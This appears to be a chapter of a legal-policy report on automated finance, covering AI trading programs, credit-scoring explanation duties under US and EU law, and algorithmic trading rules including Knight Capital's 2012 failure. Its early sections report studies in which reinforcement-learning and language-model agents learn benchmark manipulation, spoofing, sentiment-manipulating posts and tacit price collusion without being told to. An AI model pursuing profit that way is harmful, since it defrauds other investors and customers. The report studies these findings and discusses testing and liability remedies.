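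Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, argues that the EU rules deter AI misconduct poorly, partly because it is unclear what the law prohibits. He proposes a definition of manipulation centred on harm. This would protect Waddell & Reed only if harm from an honest sale didn't count, so somebody would still have to decide which harms a trader may cause.

### Programs that discover manipulation

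Rauterberg and his co-authors tested whether a program would manipulate a market without being told to. They simulated an exchange in which one program traded a share and also held a contract whose value depended on a benchmark, the average price of all trades weighted by their size. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, with total profit as its only reward.

To see why manipulation might pay, suppose a firm has a contract to sell 10,000 shares at the day's average price. If it buys 1,000 shares for 20 cents more than each is worth, it loses $200. If those purchases raise the average by 5 cents, the contract brings in an extra $500. The programs learned to do roughly this, trading heavily at a loss to move the benchmark. The team trained them separately with two learning methods, and both produced strategies that would probably be unlawful if a person had chosen them.

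Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, used an earlier version of the model with ten ordinary traders, one manipulator and 10,000 time steps. The researchers wrote the manipulator's strategies themselves. It could shift its prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 points in a market where the share was worth about 100,000, and in every setting it settled on 2,500, or 2.5%. The other traders gained on average because the manipulator was overpaying them, while people outside the market who held the opposite side of the benchmark contract lost. Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, report much the same pattern after adding learned strategies. This pattern complicates enforcement because the traders who saw the odd prices had no reason to complain.

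Rauterberg's essay shows that such learning is possible, but it doesn't report how large the learned effects were, so it can't tell us how much damage they would do. The phrase "nobody chose it" also understates the firm's responsibility in his example, because somebody decided to let a profit-seeking program trade a share while the firm held a large contract that depended on the share's price. A regulator could ban that combination, or require firms to leave the contract out of the program's reward, without resolving any question about machine intent.

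Spoofing needs no such contract. In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2023) put a simple profit-seeking program into a simulated market, where it learned spoofing as its best strategy. Cartea and colleagues reached a more general result by studying the market rather than one program. They gave a hypothetical market maker only ordinary orders to choose from and worked out when the most profitable sequence would amount to spoofing. Every Nasdaq stock they examined met those conditions for some range of the firm's tolerance for holding unsold shares. Spoofing increased with this tolerance, because a fake order that trades by accident does less harm to a firm that doesn't mind the extra shares. It decreased as bid-ask spreads narrowed. When two market makers trained their programs live in the same market, the programs learned to exploit each other's fake orders.

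*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) describes a more recent experiment on how much data a program needs to discover manipulation. In the simulated market, large trades move the price less per share than small ones. In the main setting, a trade ten times as large moves the price only about 1.26 times as far. For example, with invented prices, a program might buy 100 shares ten times, raising the price by a cent each time, and then sell all 1,000 at once. If every trade goes through halfway between the old and new prices, the program buys at an average of 5 cents above the starting price. Its sale begins at 10 cents above the starting price and lowers the price by 1.26 cents, so it sells at about 9.4 cents above the start and makes roughly $44. If the price moved in proportion to trade size, the profit would be zero.

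The program had to begin and end with no shares, so it could profit on average only by moving the price. At moderate volatility it learned to do this from fairly little data. It beat a method that started with the correct equations but had to estimate their parameters. At high volatility every method failed, because random price changes hid the effect of the trades. The program could find a profitable manipulation because the researchers had built a market that allowed one, though their model also charges for trading quickly, which limits the profit. Such opportunities may be rarer in real markets, or may disappear once other traders notice them.

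A program can move a share's price by posting about it as well as by trading it. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025), a trading agent that controlled a language model learned to profit by changing the tone of its posts.

### Collusion without an agreement

US antitrust law forbids contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law forbids agreements and "concerted practices". Two shops that watch each other's prices and separately decide not to start a price war usually break neither law. Allowing this has seemed tolerable because people find it hard to keep prices high without talking to each other. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, argues that learning programs may not have this difficulty.

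His main evidence is an experiment by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Two programs were each given the true value of an asset and chose how much of it to trade. If both traded heavily on this information, they quickly pushed the price towards the true value and left themselves little profit. If both held back, both earned more, but each could earn more still by trading harder while the other held back. Each program used Q-learning. It kept a table estimating the payoff from each of 15 order sizes in each situation it might face, usually chose the size with the highest estimate, sometimes tried another at random, and then updated the table. The programs couldn't communicate, and remembered only the previous period's price and value.

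The result depended on how much random trading by other people obscured the price. With little random trading, the programs earned about 10% more than competitive profits, around three quarters of the 13% or so that a perfect cartel would have gained. After the programs had finished learning, the researchers disturbed the price. A small disturbance had no effect. After a larger one, both programs traded aggressively in the next period, which reduced their own profits, and had largely stopped a period later, a pattern that looks like a cartel punishing a cheat. When the researchers removed the programs' memory of the last price, the extra profit fell to zero, which is strong evidence that the punishment sustained the arrangement.

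When there was a lot of random trading, the programs also made extra profits, but for a different reason, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". If a program lost heavily on an aggressive trade through bad luck, it avoided that trade from then on and never learned that it was good on average. Both programs ended up trading too cautiously, and two traders earn more when both trade cautiously than when both trade aggressively.

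Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires a secret agreement. That is close to right as a description of existing law, and it is a good objection to prosecuting anyone over artificial stupidity, since a firm can hardly be guilty of trading too cautiously. The punishing programs are a harder case because they do what the law tries to stop cartels from doing, and other investors lose just as much as they would if two traders had agreed to it.

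Goldstein also describes newer work in which programs that can plan ahead learned something closer to manipulation, again with no way to communicate. They pushed the price beyond what the news justified, drew in traders who follow trends, and then sold to them.

### Realism and speed

Dou and colleagues present their experiment as a proof of concept. They ran each version 1,000 times and let the programs trade until none had changed its strategy for a million periods in a row. That took between 20 million and about 50 billion periods. If each period lasted a second, the shortest run would equal more than three years of US stock trading and the longest about 8,500 years. If each lasted a millisecond, the shortest would take less than a trading day and the longest about eight and a half years.

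A firm could train its program in a simulator instead of waiting for it to learn at the market's speed. Using 400 processor cores, Dou and colleagues finished all the runs of an experiment within about six hours. But a program trained that way has learned to cooperate with simulated rivals, and a real rival may use a different learning method or change its method every month. In the main experiments, all the programs used the same learning method with the same settings. Dou and colleagues reply that firms may well have similar software if they build on the same underlying models.

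Goldstein argues that results about programs transfer to real markets better than results about people, because a program doesn't behave differently just because it is in a laboratory. That is true of a program that consists of a table of numbers, but the objection is mostly about the simulated market, which has few traders, fixed rules and no new firms arriving to take the extra profit. Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025), in *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, used a market calibrated to resemble a real one more closely. Their AI traders behaved broadly as a fully informed investor should in theory, but fell short when many of them were learning at once. If programs struggle to learn to trade well under those conditions, they may also struggle to learn to collude.

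Language models weaken the objection about speed. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, who studied these models partly because Q-learning programs need a lot of training and may be open to exploitation by competitors. A language model is already trained and takes instructions in ordinary English. Fish and colleagues found that language models setting prices for competing sellers reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to collude.

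The size of the effect varies widely. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), identical agents that gave high weight to future profits raised prices by 57% when they ran on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and by 22% when they ran on DeepSeek-R1. When the GPT-5-mini agents gave most weight to immediate profit, prices fell by 29%. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one didn't necessarily help customers, because the smaller one could follow the larger one's price. The wording of the agents' instructions also affected their behavior. Those instructions could be useful evidence, as Coscia's request for a decoy was, but "think about the long term" is normal business advice and would prove very little.

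These experiments are also simulations, and they concern shop prices rather than share prices. Such agents may soon be in real use, however. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents, which Anthropic released in September 2026. In financial markets, the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, told Butler, in *Trading bots are evolving*, that manipulation by AI is "a realistic concern", but that it had no specific information or statistics showing that this was already happening. Regulators might miss it because they lack good data on which firms use which programs. There is good evidence that programs could learn to manipulate markets, but no case has been confirmed so far.

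### Changing the rules

One fix is to make recklessness enough for spoofing liability. The Dodd-Frank Act has a similar rule in the clause just before the spoofing ban, which forbids "reckless disregard" for orderly trading during the closing period. A firm that let a profit-seeking program trade towards a benchmark, years after researchers had published what such programs do, would have trouble claiming it hadn't known the risk. But recklessness still requires a danger that somebody knew about or that was too obvious to miss. The standard would therefore work well for spoofing, which everyone in the industry has heard of, but badly for a form of manipulation that first appeared in a program's trading. It could also make some firms reluctant to look closely at what their programs are doing.

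Strict liability would avoid this by holding the firm responsible regardless of what anyone knew. Senator Mark Warner's Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a December 2023 bill that never became law, would have moved partway towards strict liability. It would have removed the need to prove intent when someone used AI, unless that person had taken "reasonable steps" to prevent the violation. Rauterberg, whose research partly inspired the bill, reads it as replacing intent with something like negligence. He supports the general approach but favours milder penalties and more rules that apply in advance.

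Intent helps define the violation in the spoofing ban, as well as establishing blame. If Congress deleted the words about intent, the ban would cover anyone who places an order and cancels it, as market makers routinely do. Strict liability would therefore need a different test of what counts as a violation. The obvious candidate is an effects test like the EU's, which would bring the same uncertainty about honest traders. Filippo Annunziata, a law professor at Bocconi University, told Butler that the EU should give supervisors better tools for spotting manipulation rather than revise its rules. Goldstein told her that regulation has to "step up". Annunziata has the better case on spoofing by one firm's program, because the EU ban already covers it. Goldstein's case is stronger for collusion without an agreement, since better detection would only find conduct that the law allows.

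Firms could also have a duty to test their programs for manipulation before using them. A firm could use Cartea and colleagues' conditions to identify which settings make spoofing profitable, then train its program not to spoof, as Byrd did. He trained a second program to recognise spoofing and used it to reduce the trading program's reward whenever it spoofed. The trading program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. Annunziata suggests that developers build in circuit breakers that halt a program before it manipulates a price.

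All of these depend on knowing what to look for. Byrd trained his recogniser on a spoofer he had written himself, so it might miss a form of manipulation that no human has tried, and a program that keeps learning after it passes a test may later behave differently. Even so, tests for known kinds of manipulation would cover the most likely cases, and a firm that skipped them would find it hard to plead ignorance. These tests would be much less useful against collusion. A firm can test its program against copies of it or invented rivals, but whether the program ends up colluding depends on what its competitors are running, which they have good reason to keep secret.

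## Automated credit scoring and the duty to give reasons

Unlike most trading firms, a US lender must give its reasons when it turns someone down, even if a model made the decision. That duty dates from 1976 and has mostly survived automation, because it falls on the lender, who can't escape it by buying the model from someone else. In Europe, having one company produce the score and another make the loan threatened to leave a gap in the rules, but the EU's highest court closed most of it in 2023. It is harder to tell whether the reasons people receive are accurate.

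The ban on discrimination has weakened more. In 2026 the US consumer-finance regulator decided that unequal effects without intent no longer count as discrimination under the main federal credit law. This makes a model's decisions harder to challenge.

### What a US lender owes a rejected applicant

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Congress added the duty to give reasons two years later. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history, which says applicants would benefit from learning, for example, that they had changed jobs too recently, rather than only that they had failed to meet the lender's standards. An applicant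 who knows the reason can correct a mistake or become more creditworthy. Congress also hoped that lenders who had to explain their decisions would discriminate less.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applies the Act through Regulation B, which defines a creditor as anyone who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business, including decisions about terms. This definition is based on activity and covers an investor who influences a decision by indicating whether it will buy the loan. A car dealer who only passes applications to lenders is a creditor for the ban on discrimination, but doesn't have to send notices. The Act itself also covers anyone who "regularly arranges" credit.

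A company that only sells credit scores usually falls outside the definition of a creditor. In the CFPB's sample refusal letter, the lender tells the applicant that the credit reporting agency "played no part in our decision" and can't supply the reasons. That will sound odd to an applicant who was refused because of that agency's score, but it makes clear that the lender has to explain the refusal. A lender may use a scoring system that another company built, as long as it checks that the system works on its own borrowers. The gap in coverage that let trading firms avoid a dealer's duties in the Treasury market matters less here, because there is always a lender responsible for giving reasons.

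A lender must send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, and usually when it closes an account, worsens one customer's terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives the lender 30 days from a completed application. The notice must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender can't just write that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the passing score. The reasons must be the main ones and accurately describe what the lender scored. If a model rejects her before a human sees the application, the reasons must come from the model.

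A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that two years was too short or that three would have been enough.

When a lender has bought a score from another company, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it, usually no more than four. This list doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which requires the lender to tell a rejected applicant the actual reason, such as overdue debts on her credit report.

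### Turning a score into reasons

Suppose Ruth, who sold her shares earlier, asks an invented lender called Cedar for a loan. Cedar's model gives points for five factors, and an applicant needs 200 points to pass. Ruth gets 180.

CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* accepts two ways of choosing the reasons Cedar gives for refusing her. Cedar can compare her points on each factor with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark, or with the average for all applicants. In either case, the reasons are the factors on which she fell furthest below the average.

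| Factor | Ruth's points | Average, barely passed | Ruth's shortfall | Average, all applicants | Ruth's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 50 | 55 | 5 | 75 | 25 |
| Card balances | 30 | 45 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 45 | 10 | 47 | 12 |
| Debt compared with income | 45 | 37 | none | 40 | none |
| Recent applications | 20 | 20 | none | 22 | 2 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | | 234 | |

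If Cedar lists two reasons, it will cite Ruth's card balances and the length of her credit history under the first comparison. Under the second, it will cite her past payments first, then her card balances. Her past payments rank only third in the first comparison because people who barely pass tend to have missed payments too, so Ruth doesn't stand out among them.

Both lists are accurate. If she matched the relevant average on the two factors in either list, she would pass, with 205 points under the first and 225 under the second. But suppose her record wrongly shows a missed payment. She would know to check it if she received the second list, but might never look if she received the first. Listing three reasons would solve the problem here, but a list of reasons from a model with hundreds of variables will always leave something out, since the CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely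 to help.

Cedar's points add up, but in many newer models the effect of one factor depends on another, so there may be no single correct number of points to assign to each. Suppose a model takes off 30 points when someone has both high balances and a short history, but nothing for either alone. Fixing either would restore all 30 points, so each could reasonably be called the whole reason. One common method, the Shapley value, averages a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Whichever of the two is added first takes off nothing and whichever is added second takes off 30, so each is assigned 15. This is a sensible convention, but it would rank a separate factor that took off 20 points above both, even though the applicant would gain more by reducing her balances.

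A lender may use another method if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either accepted comparison. The accepted comparisons can give different results, so this leaves the lender considerable freedom. A lender that wanted to keep an embarrassing factor off the notice could probably find a defensible method that omits it, although the rules forbid leaving out a principal reason.

### The circulars that no longer stand

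The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that lenders couldn't use a model so complex that it prevented them from giving accurate reasons for refusing credit, and that not understanding their own methods was no defense. A footnote added that lenders could use after-the-fact explanation methods, which approximate what a model did, only if they could check that the approximation was accurate. That may be impossible for the most opaque models.

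The CFPB's sample notice has a checklist of common reasons. In a second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), Rohit Chopra, then the agency's director, warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason when the real one wasn't listed. If a model rejected someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" probably wouldn't be an adequate explanation. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where he shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, or give some similar detail, and not just write "purchasing history".

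The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, reports that they were among 67 documents the agency withdrew that day, and explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC 2025).

The legal duty survived, because the circulars only interpreted Regulation B. The regulation and its official comments still require specific and accurate reasons, and still contain the warning about ticking the closest reason. Because the rule requires an accurate description of what the lender actually scored, a lender would now have only a weak argument that an unverified approximation is good enough if it's the best available. But lenders have lost the plainest statement of how the rule applies to opaque models, and they have less reason to expect the CFPB to enforce it.

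### Unequal effects and two investigations

A lender can give accurate, specific reasons for refusing applicants and still discriminate. Disparate-impact liability covers policies that disproportionately harm a protected group without adequate business justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

Suppose Cedar's model considers how often former students of an applicant's college default on their loans. The model approves 75% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants. Without the college factor, it would approve 74% and 68%, and Cedar's losses would hardly change. A plaintiff claiming disparate impact would first have to show that the factor causes much of the difference. Cedar would then have to show a legitimate business need for it. Even then, Cedar could lose if a less unequal method would serve that need about as well, as dropping the factor probably would.

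In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson drew wide attention to automated credit decisions when he wrote on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Goldman Sachs issued the card and made the credit decisions. New York's Department of Financial Services examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. The bank could identify the factors behind the decisions people had complained about, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments. Spouses who share their money may still have very different credit records, especially if the accounts are in one person's name.

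The department did criticize the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. The notice duty may not have helped much, because adverse action includes refusing to grant credit in "substantially the amount" requested, and a person who asks for a card without naming a limit and gets a small one has arguably not been refused anything. The investigation is good evidence that existing law let a regulator examine a model, and reasonable evidence that this model didn't discriminate by sex. It also shows that a lender can have a decent explanation and fail to give it to the customer.

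In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, under consumer-protection and fair-lending laws. The state alleged that Earnest had not adequately tested its models for unequal effects. One model used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said had put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The state also alleged that Earnest had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had sent some people inaccurate reasons for refusal. The settlement required Earnest to test its models and improve its oversight of them.

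A settlement doesn't prove the allegations, but the case shows that a state could apply fairly old laws to a lender's choice of variables without having to show that anyone at the company was biased. The disparate-impact part would be harder to bring under ECOA today.

### Disparate impact after July 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains. It took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* calls this the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency in charge of the Act has read it this way. The CFPB received about 64,500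 comments on the proposal, most of them opposed, and adopted it unchanged.

According to KPMG (2026), the CFPB argues that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics does not refer to the effects of an action. This is a respectable argument, since the federal ban on employment discrimination includes language about adverse effects on workers that ECOA lacks. But in 1976 congressional committees pointed to employment cases that used an effects test as a guide to interpreting ECOA, and regulators followed that guidance for decades. Judges don't have to defer to either the old reading or the new one, since the Supreme Court has abandoned *Chevron* deference. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

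They may soon have to decide, because on October 29 the National Urban League, which is a civil rights group, and an association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. This is the second suit over the rule, according to the headline of Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. In *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, Rouzer (2026) sets out the case on behalf of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who include the National Consumer Law Center. The plaintiffs also object to two other changes, which narrow the ban on discouraging applicants and restrict lending programs for disadvantaged groups. Rouzer notes that in 2023 lenders still refused mortgages to applicants of color more often than to white applicants with similar credit scores and incomes. That difference is a good reason to keep looking for discrimination,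 but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from models.

For now, ECOA's regulation no longer supports disparate-impact claims. Other federal agencies have stopped bringing them too, and the Federal Trade Commission did the same in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Mortgages are a partial exception because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. An agency can't overrule that holding, so private plaintiffs can still sue.

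Some states are strengthening fair-lending protections as the federal government retreats. California's legislature passed a bill to let the state do more enforcement (Place, 2026, *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, which mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Their argument has some merit, because a lender can't measure its model's effect on Black applicants without estimating who is Black, and it may then choose between models partly on that basis. One reply is that the lender applies the chosen model to everyone. Whether a court accepts that reply may depend on how much accuracy the lender gave up.

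The CFPB's removal of the effects test matters more for models than for loan officers. A loan officer who dislikes some group may write something incriminating, but a model that uses college default rates to predict repayment has no attitude to uncover. A lender that deliberately picks a neutral factor as a substitute for race still discriminates intentionally. If nobody picked the factor for that reason, ECOA now has a gap much like the one in the US spoofing ban, which also requires intent. The removal of the test created this gap, not automation, since the test could already cover a model nobody had designed to discriminate.

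### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorizes it with suitable safeguards. The right to information about a decision's logic applies to the same decisions.

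In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a person known in the court records as OQ after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held and an explanation. The agency supplied the score and a general account of how it calculated scores, but treated the particular inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had made no decision, because it only gave information to its customers, who decided whether to lend.

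If that was right, both companies could avoid the duty to give reasons. SCHUFA's scoring was fully automated, but SCHUFA hadn't made the decision. The lender had, but if an employee had looked at the score and sent the refusal, it could argue that the decision wasn't solely automated. Even if the lender did have to explain the decision, it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. OQ could end up unprotected, although a computer had effectively settled the matter. After the data protection regulator in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, a court in Wiesbaden noticed this problem and referred it to the EU's Court of Justice.

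The Court of Justice ruled on December 7, 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the exceptions. The Court of Justice doubted that the German statute on scoring provided a valid one, but left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

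The judgment sensibly attached the duty to the company that had the information. But whether SCHUFA has made a "decision" now depends on what its customers do. Suppose one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another, after looking at their bank statements, lends to 40% of them. SCHUFA probably made the decision at the first bank and probably didn't at the second, though its program did the same work for both. The court gave no percentage at which strong reliance begins. A bank could also add a human reviewer who almost never disagrees with the score to try to avoid the rule, although the judgment gives a regulator good grounds to check how often the reviewer disagrees.

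### What counts as an explanation

The court considered the content of the explanation on February 27, 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained the assessment properly, but she couldn't get the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling.

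The Court of Justice held that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula doesn't satisfy this duty, because most people couldn't understand it. Nor does a detailed description of every step. The company might satisfy it by telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome. It can't refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. If it claims secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs her interest against the company's.

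Cedar might tell Ruth that she would have passed if lower card balances had earned her 20 more points, and how low those balances would have to be. That would help her more than a US notice reading "card balances". It wouldn't solve the problem of choosing reasons, though, because other changes could also earn her 20 points. A company could truthfully suggest either the easiest change for Ruth to make or the one least embarrassing to itself.

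SCHUFA later announced a simpler score based on 12 criteria, which it said consumers would be able to understand. The court cases were probably one of several reasons for the change. If the simpler score predicts repayment nearly as well as the old one, much of the earlier secrecy and complexity was unnecessary.

### The AI Act's duties on credit scoring

The AI Act's high-risk category covers credit scoring, with an exception for detecting fraud. Most of the duties fall on the company that supplies the system, but a lender must assess how the system might affect people's fundamental rights before using it, and must monitor it in use. These duties apply whether or not the final decision was "solely" automated, so a lender can't avoid them by having an employee approve each refusal.

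The Act also gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer, who must explain the role that the system played and the main elements of the decision. This works well if a bank runs the model itself. If SCHUFA runs the model and sells only the score, the bank may argue that it isn't using an AI system at all, while SCHUFA may again argue that it doesn't decide who gets a loan. A court could treat the score as the decision, as it did in 2023, though it is remarkable that a law written with credit scoring in mind could need the same solution.

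Nobody has had to test that yet, because EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to delay the high-risk duties, which were due to start on August 2, 2026. Those for credit scoring now start on December 2, 2027. Until then, borrowers must rely on the older data protection law and consumer credit law. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose national rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, addresses the lender more directly. If the lender's assessment of a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower can ask the lender for a clear explanation and a human review of the decision.

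### Whether the old duties held

The case that technology-neutral rules coped with automation is stronger for credit than for trading. Congress wrote the duty to give reasons before lenders used machine learning, and the duty applies to models without any change in wording. New York could examine Goldman's model and Massachusetts could challenge Earnest's without a special law on algorithms. In Europe, judges closed the most serious gap by reading the word "decision" in the GDPR broadly. Supporters of general duties can fairly point out that the GDPR was already protecting borrowers while the AI Act's rules on credit scoring had yet to take effect.

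Critics can reply that these successes were slow and mostly legal. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment, in a dispute that began with a cheap phone contract, came more than five years after an Austrian court found the company's explanation inadequate. Few people would pursue a loan refusal that far. In the United States, a rejected applicant gets a notice within weeks, but usually has no way to tell whether it is accurate. The CFPB reported in January 2025 that its examiners had told some credit-card lenders to test the methods they used to choose the reasons they gave applicants, which suggests that those lenders hadn't tested them properly.

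The critics seem right that compliance on paper is weak evidence that the reasons are accurate. Every rejected applicant could receive four plausible reasons even if many were wrong. Regulators could test the reasons by taking a sample of refusals, improving only the factors named in each notice, and running the model again. If the result changed no more often than it did after improving factors chosen at random, the notices would be worthless as explanations. Regulators could also apply both comparisons the CFPB accepts to the same refusals to see how often the main reasons differed. Lenders have the models and the records, so these tests would take little work compared with reconstructing a flash crash.

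On May 1, 2026, the CFPB instead dropped the reasons for refusal from the data it will require lenders to report on small-business loans. This will make it harder for outsiders to check whether those lenders give similar businesses similar reasons.

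## Whether rules written for algorithms worked better

After the flash crash of 2010, regulators in the United States and Europe wrote rules with automated trading in mind. There is little evidence that these rules made accidents rarer, although automatic limits of the kind they require clearly made one accident smaller. Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 both lacked controls that the rules already required, so those accidents reflect poor compliance more than bad rules. On August 24, 2015, however, the exchanges followed the rule on trading halts and the halts still helped to disrupt the market, so the problem was the rule itself.

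### What the rules require

The SEC adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. It applies to any broker or dealer that can send orders straight to an exchange, and covers the firm's own trading as well as its customers'. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the firm needs controls "reasonably designed" to stop erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset limit. The firm's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Suppose Alder, Ruth's broker, sets a limit of $1 million for her account. If she means to sell a thousand shares at $20 but accidentally enters a million, Alder's system should reject the order before it reaches the exchange.

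The price bands, officially called Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), limit prices rather than orders. They began in 2013 and replaced simpler circuit breakers for individual stocks. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how they work. A computer averages a share's trade prices over the previous five minutes and sets a band around the average. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If a large company's average is $20.00, its shares can trade between $19.00 and $21.00. When the lowest offer falls to $19.00, traders have 15 seconds to buy the shares offered at that price or cancel the offers. Otherwise, trading stops on every exchange for five minutes and restarts with an auction. The slide that cost Ruth $300 ended at $19.30, so the bands wouldn't have interrupted it.

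Article 17 of MiFID II, which has applied in the EU since January 2018, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to notify regulators. Under detailed technical standards, these firms must test an algorithm away from the live market before using it, and again after any substantial change. They must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately, and their monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds. Firms must also label their records and trade reports with codes identifying the algorithm that made the investment decision and the algorithm that carried it out. Investigators can use these codes to find the right program, but not to learn why it traded.

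Article 17 also requires a firm that uses an algorithm to make markets to agree with the exchange that it will keep quoting for a set part of the day. US dealer registration does not impose this duty. But the European duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, which is when sellers most need somebody to keep bidding.

Only Article 17 refers specifically to algorithms. The Market Access Rule covers typing mistakes as well as malfunctioning programs, and the price bands apply to everyone's orders. Regulators adopted both in response to automation, but the wording is largely technology-neutral. If these two rules worked, their success could count partly in favor of neutral rules.

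### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order router, SMARS, received 212 small orders from retail customers and sent millions of orders to the market. In about 45 minutes it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had to buy back another $3.15 billion that it had sold. It lost more than $460 million.

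SMARS normally split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old function called Power Peg had done the same, with a counter that stopped it once the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that used to turn on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with that setting reached that server on August 1, they started Power Peg, which kept running because its counter no longer worked.

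Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After trading began, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight could have caught the error by automatically comparing the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. It also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades piled up, but exceeding the limit didn't stop any orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic limit on that account could have stopped SMARS almost immediately. Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't show the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

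The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year. The SEC found that Knight had broken it in several ways, including by having no firm-wide risk limit that would automatically block orders. Knight paid $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

Knight failed mainly by not complying with the rule, but the rule depended heavily on firms checking themselves. Knight's chief executive had signed a certificate for 2012 that didn't state that the controls complied with the rule, and the SEC brought its case only after the accident. Even without a rule, Knight had reason to be careful because it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. That evidently wasn't enough, perhaps because an accident like this seemed so unlikely. Other investors could also lose money, since the price of 37 stocks moved more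 than 10% while Knight was doing over half the trading in them.

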